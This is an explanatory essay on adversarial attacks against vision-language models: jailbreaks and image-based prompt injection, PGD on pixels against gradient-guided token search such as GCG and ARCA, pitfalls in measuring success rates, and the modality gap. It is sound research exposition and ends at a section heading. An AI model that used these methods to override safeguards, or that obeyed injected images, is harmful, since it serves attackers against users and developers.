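# From Adversarial Text to Adversarial Images: How Attacks Cross from Tokens to Pixels in Vision-Language Models

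## What does a model receive when it is given text, and what when it is given an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate computer programs from screenshots. Like text-only language models, VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make a model behave in ways its developer or user does not want. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which a user gives a model to make it comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. The first jailbreaks were text. When models began to accept images, researchers started to ask whether a text attack would still work when put into an image, and whether it would work better or worse.

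Most of the founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used small open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, partly because commercial systems did not yet offer image input to everyone. These are adapter-based models, built by training a layer to connect an existing vision network to an existing language model. Many newer models keep that layout, so following one sentence and one photograph through it still explains much of how they process text and images.

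### The sentence

When a model is given the sentence "The dog is asleep on the sofa," a program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are items from the model's fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. As *Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new item, and repeats. Common words end up as one token, while rare words are split into several. The original LLaMA, the language model underneath many early VLMs, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). *AdaptBPE* (2026) gives larger vocabularies for Llama 3, with about 128,000 tokens, and the multilingual model BLOOM, with 250,880.

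Each token has a number, which the model uses only to look up a row in its embedding table. Tokens with adjacent numbers, such as 4,000 and 4,001, may have nothing in common. The table has one row per token, and that row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. In the Qwen3.5 models of 2026, a row holds 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model's size. The network's layers then process the sentence as a short sequence of these vectors. "Dog" has the same embedding in every sentence, and the surrounding words affect how the model represents it only as the layers mix the vectors.

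### The photograph

The photograph arrives as a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 values. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, pass these values $X_v$ through a vision encoder $g$, the network that turns pixels into vectors. It cuts the picture into square patches, computes a vector for each and mixes information between them. A projector then maps the results into the space of the language model's token embeddings. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single trained matrix $W$:

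$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v).$$

The vectors in $H_v$ are the image tokens. Each represents part of the picture and has the same length as a word's embedding, so the language model can process it without modification. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, so that the language model would produce the right captions. They compared this stage to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The comparison is only partly right, because a projector doesn't choose from a list of tokens as a text tokenizer does.

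According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, producing 4,096 patch vectors. It averages neighbouring vectors to reduce them to 256, then uses a linear projection to bring these to the language model's vector length. The same image becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL, by the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025). A photograph therefore takes up about as many tokens as a few hundred words.

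The two streams then join. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the whole model as

$$\theta(x^T, x^I) = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T)\,\|\,\phi_{enc}(x^I)\big),$$

where $x^T$ is the text, $x^I$ the image, and the double bar means that one sequence of vectors follows the other. (They leave out the projector for simplicity.) Newer models elaborate on this without abandoning it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token, plus extra image vectors that the model adds inside the first three layers of the language model. Even Qwen3.5, which its developers trained natively on mixed text and images, has a vision encoder whose output enters the stream of text tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains.

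### A list on one side only

Text input can only give the model a sequence of rows from its embedding table. With LLaMA's vocabulary, that means one of 32,000 possible vectors at each position. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* that image tokens are not limited to this set. The projector's output vectors may lie between two rows of the table or far from all of them.

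In practice, image tokens tend to lie far from the word embeddings. Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model on the language model Qwen2.5-3B and compared image tokens with every word embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most patches the best match scored only about 0.1, and the matching strings usually had nothing to do with what the patch showed. The word embeddings are themselves spread out, which leaves plenty of space between them for image tokens. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.04 between text tokens, against 0.38 between image tokens.

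*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens are already organised by meaning when they enter the language model, because the vision encoder has already processed the image, while text tokens acquire their meaning layer by layer. Image vectors can be organised in this way and still occupy a separate region from the text vectors, a separation known as the modality gap.

An attacker sets the pixels of an image, so they can produce only the image tokens that the encoder and projector compute from some picture, not arbitrary vectors. Early-fusion models instead turn the image into tokens from a fixed list, using compression methods such as those that *VoT* (2026) reviews, and process these in one sequence with the text.

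### Why 256 levels count as continuous

Images, like text, are discrete, since files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. But software rescales these values to real numbers, commonly between 0 and 1, before the network receives them, as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes, and the network's arithmetic works for any value in that range. Attackers therefore adjust the pixel values as if they could vary smoothly, then round to whole numbers at the end. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used this method against image classifiers, and *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) used it against VLMs.

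Rounding usually does little harm because the levels are in order and close together, so a value moves by at most half a step. Attackers often work within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change they allow to each pixel. With a budget of 8 steps out of 255, the rounding error is at most a sixteenth of the permitted change. Token numbers can't be rounded in the same way, because consecutive numbers may belong to unrelated words.

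The approximation fails for very small changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding had almost no effect when the distortion was large, but if an attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, rounding the pixel values to whole numbers can move the image back across it. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* counted 29 attack methods with this weakness. At least for classifiers, repairing it takes little computation. In the 2016 work, searching neighbouring whole-number values one pixel at a time restored the quality of the attack every time.

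### The size of the two spaces

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible sequences of 20 tokens. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $256^{150{,}528}$ possible settings, or about $10^{362{,}500}$. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison between text and an image that fill the same number of token positions. Such an image fills 32 positions in MiniGPT-4, and 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow only $10^{128}$ combinations. Even if each colour value may move by no more than 8 steps in either direction, which leaves it at most 17 settings, the image still has around $10^{185{,}000}$ possible settings.

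By these figures, an image can vary far more than a text, but this alone does not make a harmful image easier to find. Nobody can try all $10^{90}$ text sequences, let alone every image, and a larger space may contain more harmful inputs but also has more inputs to search through. How much a searcher learns from each failed attempt matters more than the size of the space. A player who is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess can find a number between one and a billion in at most thirty guesses, while a player who is told only "wrong" needs about 16,000 guesses on average to find one word in a list of 32,000. Any argument that images are the easier route for an attack therefore has to rest on how search algorithms use small changes to the input.

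### Who attacks, and what they can see

Adversarial inputs are older than chatbots. For about a decade researchers made small changes to images so that a classifier would assign the wrong label. A model that writes text can go wrong in many more ways. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish two situations.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules. The image can look like static because there is nobody to deceive. The attacker also writes the accompanying text.

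In the other case, the user is the victim. A third party hides an instruction in content that the model processes for the user, which is called a prompt injection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a job candidate's photograph in a CV. Even a chatbot without internet access is exposed, because the user supplies the picture. This attacker's task is harder in some respects, because the picture should look innocent and has to work alongside a question that the attacker neither sees nor controls. The harm can also be greater. Bailey and colleagues consider an assistant that reads web pages, holds private data and can send email, so an attacker who controls its text output in effect controls its actions.

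Attackers also differ in their access to the target. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input value would affect the output. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read replies. They may then build the attack on a surrogate model, an accessible model that stands in for the target. Adapter-based models also allow an intermediate case, often called grey-box, in which the vision encoder is public but the language model is not. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses. Of these, 58 involved image or video input, 36 assumed black-box access, and 16 assumed white-box access.

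### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" for several different results, and an attack can achieve one without the others. Suppose an attacker has a text that makes model A stop refusing requests.

Cross-modal transfer occurs when the attacker produces an image that has the same effect on model A as the original text. Cross-model transfer occurs when the original text also works on model B, even though nobody optimised it for that model. A universal attack is text that works on model A with many different requests, including ones not used to construct it.

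Bailey and colleagues write of images that "transfer" to user inputs held out from training, which is universality, and a few lines later of "model transfer", which means working on other models. Qi and colleagues call an image universal when it works with a wide range of harmful instructions, and they test separately whether it works on other models. A universal image that fails on every other model is useful only to someone who has the target's weights or a copy of them. Even if a text attack works across models, we cannot yet infer whether an image made to imitate it will.

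### What a success rate counts

Most results in this field are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them, because studies define success and combine repeated attempts differently.

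An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested text attacks on three open language models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

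An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved.

The early image studies differ in these ways. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word anywhere. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match for one type of attack and judged jailbreaks by hand. A high success rate for images in one paper and a low rate for text in another may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the attack. Comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues, for example, gave their text attack the same objective as their image attack and as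 many token positions as the image occupied.

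## Why is it harder to search over words than over pixels?

An attacker who rewrites a prompt and an attacker who alters an image can have the same aim, which is to make the model more likely to give a response they have chosen. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, express this aim as a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets better. Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the chosen response. The loss is

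$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

It is zero when the model is certain to give the response, about 2.3 when the response has a probability of one in ten, and about 13.8 at one in a million.

The chosen response is normally only the opening of a reply. An attacker rarely knows the wording of a full answer in advance, and Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue on its own. A fixed opening also makes the loss faster to compute, because the model can score all its tokens in one pass, treating the earlier ones as already produced. A free reply has to be generated token by token before it can be judged.

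An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients for both text and images, because every operation between the input vectors and the loss is differentiable. Text is harder to search because the gradient is harder to use.

### Descent on pixels

For images the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value at once. The attacker then moves each value a small distance $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ around the original image $x_0$:

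$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_k))\big).$$

The pulling back is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD). *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to an older attack on image classifiers that took a single large step. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current image.

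Tiny changes to pixels are enough because their effects add up. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image moves by 8/255 of its range in the direction that lowers the loss, the loss falls by roughly 4,700 times the average size of a derivative, as long as the linear estimate holds. Apart from a little rounding, every step also produces an image that the attacker can upload.

### Four words on a plane

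An attacker can take the same step on a token's embedding, but the new vector is no longer a row of the embedding table, so no word corresponds to it. Zou and colleagues report that, in their informal experience, it is fairly trivial to attack a language model by adjusting such vectors freely. But the vectors usually match no sequence of tokens, so an attacker can't enter them into public chat services, which accept only text.

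The obvious repair is to replace the vector with the nearest word. An invented example shows why this can fail. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, that the vocabulary has four words, and that the loss for a one-word prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = (u-1)^2 + 4v^2.$$

The lowest point is at $(1, 0)$, where there is no word. The prompt starts as "cat".

| Word | Embedding | Actual loss | Loss predicted from the gradient at "cat" |
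|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lamp | (1, 0.6) | 1.44 | −1.00 |
| seven | (1.6, −0.2) | 0.52 | −2.20 |
| river | (2.5, 0) | 2.25 | −4.00 |

At "cat" the gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so the loss falls as $u$ grows. A descent step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to $(0.8, 0)$, where the loss is 0.04. The nearest word to that point is "lamp", at a distance of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for "cat" and 0.82 for "seven". Rounding to "lamp" raises the loss to 1.44, which is higher than the loss at "cat", where the attacker started.

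Smaller steps don't help, because any step that stops short of $u = 0.68$ rounds back to "cat". Optimising for longer doesn't help either, because "lamp" is also the word nearest to the exact minimum. The vocabulary does contain an improvement, "seven", but this procedure never finds it.

If $u$ and $v$ were pixel values between 0 and 1, the step to $(0.8, 0)$ would have given valid values, because 0.8 is exactly level 204 out of 255. Other values might need rounding, but never by more than about 0.002. Real models embed tens of thousands of words in thousands of dimensions, but the gaps between words are still large compared with the distance over which a gradient is reliable.

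### Gradient-guided swaps

One way around the problem is never to leave the words. The attacker uses the gradient only to guess which swap would help, then makes a whole swap. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this method to fool text classifiers. For replacing token $a$ with token $b$, the estimated change in loss is

$$(e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_a} \mathcal{L},$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. A single backward pass gives the estimate for every possible swap at every position, whereas trying them all in a 20-token text with a vocabulary of 32,000 would take 640,000 passes through the model.

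The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line from one word to another, but the words may be far apart. The estimate can therefore be wrong, as the last column of the table shows. It ranks "river" first, with an impossible loss of minus 4, though "river" is the worst of the four words. A later method, AutoPrompt, uses the ranking to make a shortlist, then runs the model on those candidates to get their true losses. With a shortlist of "river" and "seven", it would choose "seven".

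Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues, differs from AutoPrompt in one respect. AutoPrompt picks one position in the text and considers replacements there. GCG draws candidate replacements from all the positions the attacker controls, tests them on the model, keeps the best single swap and repeats. Each round takes many passes through the model to change one token, while a PGD step changes every pixel with one forward and one backward pass.

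*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, which improves the estimate itself. Since straight-line estimates get worse with distance, ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. In the example, the average of the gradients at all four words is $(0.55, 0.8)$, which gives the order "cat", "seven", "lamp", "river". This ranks "seven" first among the three replacements and correctly puts "river" last.

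### Mixtures of words

Another remedy is to make text continuous during the search. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, a method that gives every position a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. At each position, the model receives an average of the word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The attacker adjusts the probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, then draws actual words from them.

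The final draw can produce a word with a higher loss than the mixture it came from. In the example, a mixture of 60% "cat" and 40% "river" lies at $(1, 0)$ and has a loss of zero, but a draw from it gives either "cat", with a loss of 1, or "river", with a loss of 2.25. GBDA reduces this risk by adding random noise during the search and sharpening the mixtures, so that the model mostly receives something close to a single word. Sharper mixtures approximate text better but make the loss less smooth. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples can fail even after a successful search, so they draw several and test each one.

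GBDA worked well against classifiers. It cut the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a set of news articles. But an attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, and many altered texts may cause that. Making a chatbot produce one particular phrase is a narrower target.

### A test with known answers

In mid-2023 Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and GBDA on that narrower task. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation and tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. This was harder because the markers that open the assistant's turn came after the attacker's text, so the attacker did not control the last tokens before the reply. With the inserted text placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, a 2019 model without safety training, 61% on LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna,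 a version of LLaMA tuned to behave as a well-mannered assistant. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same three models, respectively.

Vicuna's low figures have two possible explanations. Its training may have made it robust, so that few or no texts would produce the phrase, or such texts may exist and the search methods miss them. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they already knew a solution existed.

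The researchers took a fragment of Wikipedia text, put many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. Where there were too many possible sequences to try them all, they tried up to a million random ones. After "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but it may produce a closing square bracket if the earlier text opened one. They chose the rarest continuation, which appeared about once in a million sequences, as the target. An attack passed if it found any sequence of the permitted length that produced the target. The permitted length ranged from 2 to 20 tokens.

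| Tokens the attack may use | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA | Solved by brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted length | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

ARCA, the better of the two, missed a known solution in almost nine cases out of ten. Even with ten times as many tokens, it failed more than two-thirds of the time. Carlini and colleagues concluded that when such attacks fail on an aligned model, the failure is not evidence that the model is robust. The inference is sound, and it applies to any defence that rests mainly on the failure of known attacks. It doesn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable to text attacks, because the tests used GPT-2, with targets that Carlini and colleagues had selected for being rare, and measured only how well the attacks searched.

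The same team then attacked images with PGD on four configurations of open VLMs: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from images of random noise and sought toxic phrases from the same collection. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on all four. They had set no practical limit on the size of the change, but the changes turned out small anyway. LLaVA needed the least, with an average distortion of 0.86 against 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. (Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, though these averages differ by a factor of only three to five.)

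From these two results, they conjectured that a better search method would find texts that make aligned models produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that some input vectors make the language model produce such output, and the GPT-2 tests had shown that text attacks miss solutions that exist. This reasoning has a gap, because image tokens are not restricted to the embedding table, so the vectors that worked might not correspond to any sequence of words. Zou and colleagues make the related point that discrete tokens both make the search hard and limit the effective dimensionality of the input. A better algorithm can overcome only the difficulty of the search.

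### What GCG settled

GCG appeared the following month, co-written by Carlini and his earlier co-author Milad Nasr. In one test, the attack had to make the model output exact harmful strings averaging 16 tokens, much longer than the phrases in the earlier study. GCG succeeded in 88% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt reached 25% and 3% with the same number of candidates per round. GBDA scored zero on both models, and so did PEZ, a method that repeatedly rounds its vectors to the nearest words and takes the gradient there.

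On jailbreaks, where any real attempt to carry out the request counted as success, a single suffix built from 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. (Whether such suffixes also work on models they were not built for is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

The conjecture was right for these two models. The comparison with AutoPrompt also indicates that much of the apparent robustness had come from weak search, since considering every position instead of one raised the success rate on the same Llama 2 model from 3% to 57%. GCG's failure on the other 43% of strings therefore doesn't show that they had no solution.

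Text search has kept improving since. The closest modern counterpart to the GPT-2 tests is *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 existing methods, most of them descendants of GCG, with equal computing budgets. The task is to find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten random tokens. A solution should exist, because the input could simply ask the model to repeat the ten tokens. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best existing method still had a loss of 1.41 after automated tuning of its settings. AI agents then wrote new search algorithms, mainly by recombining parts of published methods, and reached about a tenth of that loss. With these algorithms, prompt injections succeeded in every test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model Meta trained specifically to resist them, while the best tuned older method succeeded in 82%. A developer who had tested that model only with the older methods would have overestimated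 its robustness, the mistake Carlini and colleagues warned about in 2023.

In other recent work, Lian and colleagues accept any response with the desired meaning instead of requiring a fixed target string, and they build a readable prompt piece by piece. They report an average success rate of 99.71% across 26 open models. They still call the discreteness of text the core obstacle, so the high rate reflects accepting a wider range of responses as well as a better search.

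Researchers have also returned to continuous relaxations. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of word mixtures as GBDA to build a text suffix for VLMs that keeps working when the user changes the image. They alternate between altering the image to make the suffix fail and adjusting the suffix so that it still works. They report success rates more than 30% above earlier text attacks with about 70% less computing time, on older models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Their examples aim for simple replies, such as "Yes" or a refusal, which may explain why a relaxation succeeds here after GBDA had failed on long exact strings. Reducing computation is a common motive for this work. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes GCG as highly effective but extremely computationally intensive, and uses continuous optimisation to reduce the computation needed.

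### Does continuity make images the weaker side?

In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go beyond the claim that pixels are easier to search and explicitly claim that images are inherently the weaker input. They argue that small changes to an image disturb a VLM's output more than changes to the text do, because image inputs are continuous and tokens are discrete. They support this with an experiment, a mathematical proof and their own attack, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA).

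In the experiment, they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms or added random noise to the image, and the noise changed the model's output probabilities more. But synonyms are chosen to preserve meaning, so we would expect them to have little effect on a competent model. By contrast, Guo and colleagues give an example in which inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. There is also no common scale for comparing pixel noise with synonyms, and stronger noise would presumably have had a larger effect. Neither change was adversarial, and a model's reaction to random disturbances is weak evidence of how it would react to the worst disturbance an attacker could find.

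The proof compares certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which a mathematical guarantee rules out any change in the output, here for a version of the model that averages its answers over random noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the radius for images is smaller than the radius for text. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as bounds on the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely output, their formulas are

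$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big), \qquad R_{\text{text}} = \max\Big\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\omega}\log(1 - p_A + p_B)\Big\},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $\sigma$ and $\omega$ are parameters of the noise applied to images and to text. Whoever does the analysis chooses both parameters, and the result depends on the choice. Take $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.2$, which lie within the range that Wang and colleagues consider, and set $\omega = 1$. The text radius is 0.92. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the image radius is 0.42, and images come out weaker, as claimed. With $\sigma = 2$ it is 1.68, and the order reverses.

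The derivation avoids this by letting $p_A$ approach 1 and $p_B$ approach 0, although the same appendix restricts $p_B$ to values of at least 0.1. Another step relies on the image encoder being Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. Wang and colleagues treat this upper bound as showing that the encoder generally enlarges a disturbance, but an encoder that shrank every disturbance would also satisfy it. Even a correct proof would only compare guaranteed distances, and a smaller guaranteed distance does not mean that an attack is closer.

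With access to the models' weights, VMA made four open VLMs (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL) produce sentences chosen by the attacker in about 90% of trials. However, the experiments compared altered images with unaltered ones and included no text attack with the same targets, so they show that images are a weak point but not that they are weaker than text. Studies that run both attacks on the same model are discussed later.

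Wang and colleagues also found, against their own thesis, that plain PGD at first failed to produce the exact outputs they wanted from LLaVA. They had to switch to an optimiser that averages gradients over successive steps and replace the clipping with a smooth function. Carlini and colleagues had succeeded every time with PGD on LLaVA, but they used short phrases and set practically no limit on the size of the change to the image. So a continuous input does not guarantee an easy search. Wang and colleagues also report that VMA has more trouble with longer target sentences.

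Better evidence for the importance of continuity comes from text-only models. Zou and colleagues found that attacks became easy when they let a language model's input vectors vary freely. This comparison changes only whether the input is continuous, although they mention it only as an informal observation. *HotFlip* provides further evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled a character-based news classifier in more than 90% of cases, even when they counted only confident mistakes. Against a word-based sentiment classifier, they found successful swaps of one or two words for only 2% of sentences. They suggest that a character-based model is easier to fool because it gives every possible misspelling its own vector, which fills the vector space more densely. However, the two classifiers did different tasks, and the word swaps had to pass strict tests for preserving meaning, so density can account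 for only part of the difference.

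## Why can a text prompt not simply be copied into an image's internal representation?

Because pixels are much easier to search than words, an attacker with a working text prompt might hope to carry it over to an image. If the image produced exactly the prompt's vectors in the same positions, the language model would receive the same input and respond in the same way.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on LLaVA and on PandaGPT, a chatbot that accepts images, sounds and several other kinds of input through an encoder named ImageBind. They describe the goal as an adversarial collision. For a prompt $w$, with $x^{T,w}$ as its text and $x^{I,w}$ as the image they wanted to find, the condition is

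$$\phi_{enc}(x^{I,w}) = \theta_{emb}(x^{T,w}).$$

The left side is the encoder's output for the image, and the right side is the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The notation again omits the projector. Exact equality is not strictly necessary, since vectors close to the prompt's might have the same effect. An attacker can therefore treat the distance between the two sides as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent.

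Bagdasaryan and colleagues list their attempt to copy a prompt into an image's representation among the approaches that did not work, but they don't say how close they came. Bailey and colleagues say they confirmed the failure "via informal experimentation". They could not bring an image's vectors close enough to a prompt's to affect the model's behaviour meaningfully. The direct evidence is therefore two short remarks about early models, without measurements. The reasons Bagdasaryan and colleagues give for the failure are easier to check.

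### Three obstacles

One reason is that the encoder and the embedding table come from different models, which were trained separately. In LLaVA, the vision encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, and the embedding table comes from LLaMA. The projector connects them, but its training only rewarded image tokens for leading to correct captions, whether or not those tokens resembled word embeddings.

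Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that no image produces vectors close to those of the prompt. Failing to find such an image doesn't prove this, as the GPT-2 tests showed for text, but for the first LLaVA a simple geometric argument supports their conclusion. The projector is a matrix that turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096. A matrix can't add independent dimensions, so all its outputs lie in a 1,024-dimensional slice of the larger space. On average, a quarter of the squared length of a vector in a random direction lies inside such a slice, so its cosine similarity with the closest vector there is about 0.5, and no image can do better. Word embeddings don't point in random directions, and training may have brought the slice closer to them, but an image can match them exactly only if they lie inside it.

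The prompt and the image representation may also differ in length. ImageBind compresses a whole image into one vector, which PandaGPT passes on as the equivalent of a single token, but a 20-token prompt needs 20. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, produces more than 500 image tokens from every picture, so even a perfect copy of a 20-token prompt would leave hundreds of positions filled with something else.

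Finally, replacing a photograph's vectors with the prompt's would erase the photograph's content, so the model could no longer discuss it. That would undermine a prompt injection, though not a jailbreak.

### The gap inside CLIP

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the mismatch between encoder and embedding table to the modality gap, a term from *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). That paper is mainly about CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a single vector of length 1. CLIP's contrastive training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it between the image and the other captions in the batch. Even after this training, all the image vectors lie in one region and all the text vectors in another, so photographs of dogs do not end up next to captions about dogs.

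Liang and colleagues trace this to the tendency of deep networks, even before training, to produce output vectors that lie in a narrow cone. Across 5,000 captioned photographs, pairs of CLIP image vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 and pairs of text vectors 0.51, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would average zero. In an untrained image network with random weights, the average was 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were pure noise. The nonlinear functions between layers are crucial to this effect, since networks without them showed little sign of a cone.

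The cone's direction depends on the random starting weights. Liang and colleagues started the same network 25 times and obtained 25 distinct cones from the same data. CLIP has two encoders, so it begins with two cones. To find out why training doesn't merge them, the researchers shifted the trained image and text vectors towards each other by various amounts and recomputed the loss. They concluded that contrastive training keeps the two groups apart at a distance that depends on the temperature, a parameter that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar pairs.

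They measure the gap as the distance between the centres of the two groups:

$$\|\Delta\| = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i\Big\| = 0.82,$$

where $x_i$ is an image vector and $y_i$ the vector of its caption. It is easy to misread 0.82 as the distance between an image and its own caption. The difference between the centres is the average of the differences between matched pairs, and averaging lets differences in opposite directions cancel. Matched pairs are therefore at least 0.82 apart on average, and usually more. Together with the two averages above, the figure also implies a cosine similarity of about $(0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2)/2 \approx 0.15$ between an image and a randomly chosen caption. Two unrelated photographs are about three times as similar as that.

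### A dispute over the cause

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) attribute the modality gap to the training loss. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the two on 2,048 photographs, each paired with a copy of itself. They also shifted one encoder's outputs so that the two cones coincided at the start. This setup had only one kind of input, no mismatched pairs and no initial gap. Even so, training raised a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder had produced a vector from chance to 100%. They therefore prefer the name "contrastive gap". When they fine-tuned CLIP with extra loss terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the vectors out, the distance between the centres of the image and text vectors fell from 0.66 to 0.08.

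Their main experiment shows that the loss can create a separation, but the centres ended only 0.06 apart, far less than in the real CLIP. Different starting cones or different kinds of data may still account for most of the distance in CLIP.

By contrast, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that the contrastive loss tends to close the gap. In its analysis, the gap shrinks to zero at the loss's minimum, even if the image vectors and text vectors must each stay within a cone. A gap remains only if the images and texts collapse into different lower-dimensional subspaces, and it then shrinks to the smallest angle those subspaces allow. The theorems assume idealised distributions and unlimited data in a single batch, so an actual model may stop training before it reaches this point. Fahim and colleagues' findings are partly consistent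 with this account. They observed that contrastive training squeezes the vectors into a small part of the available dimensions, and their gap closed in three dimensions, where there is little room for this.

### Between the image tokens and the words

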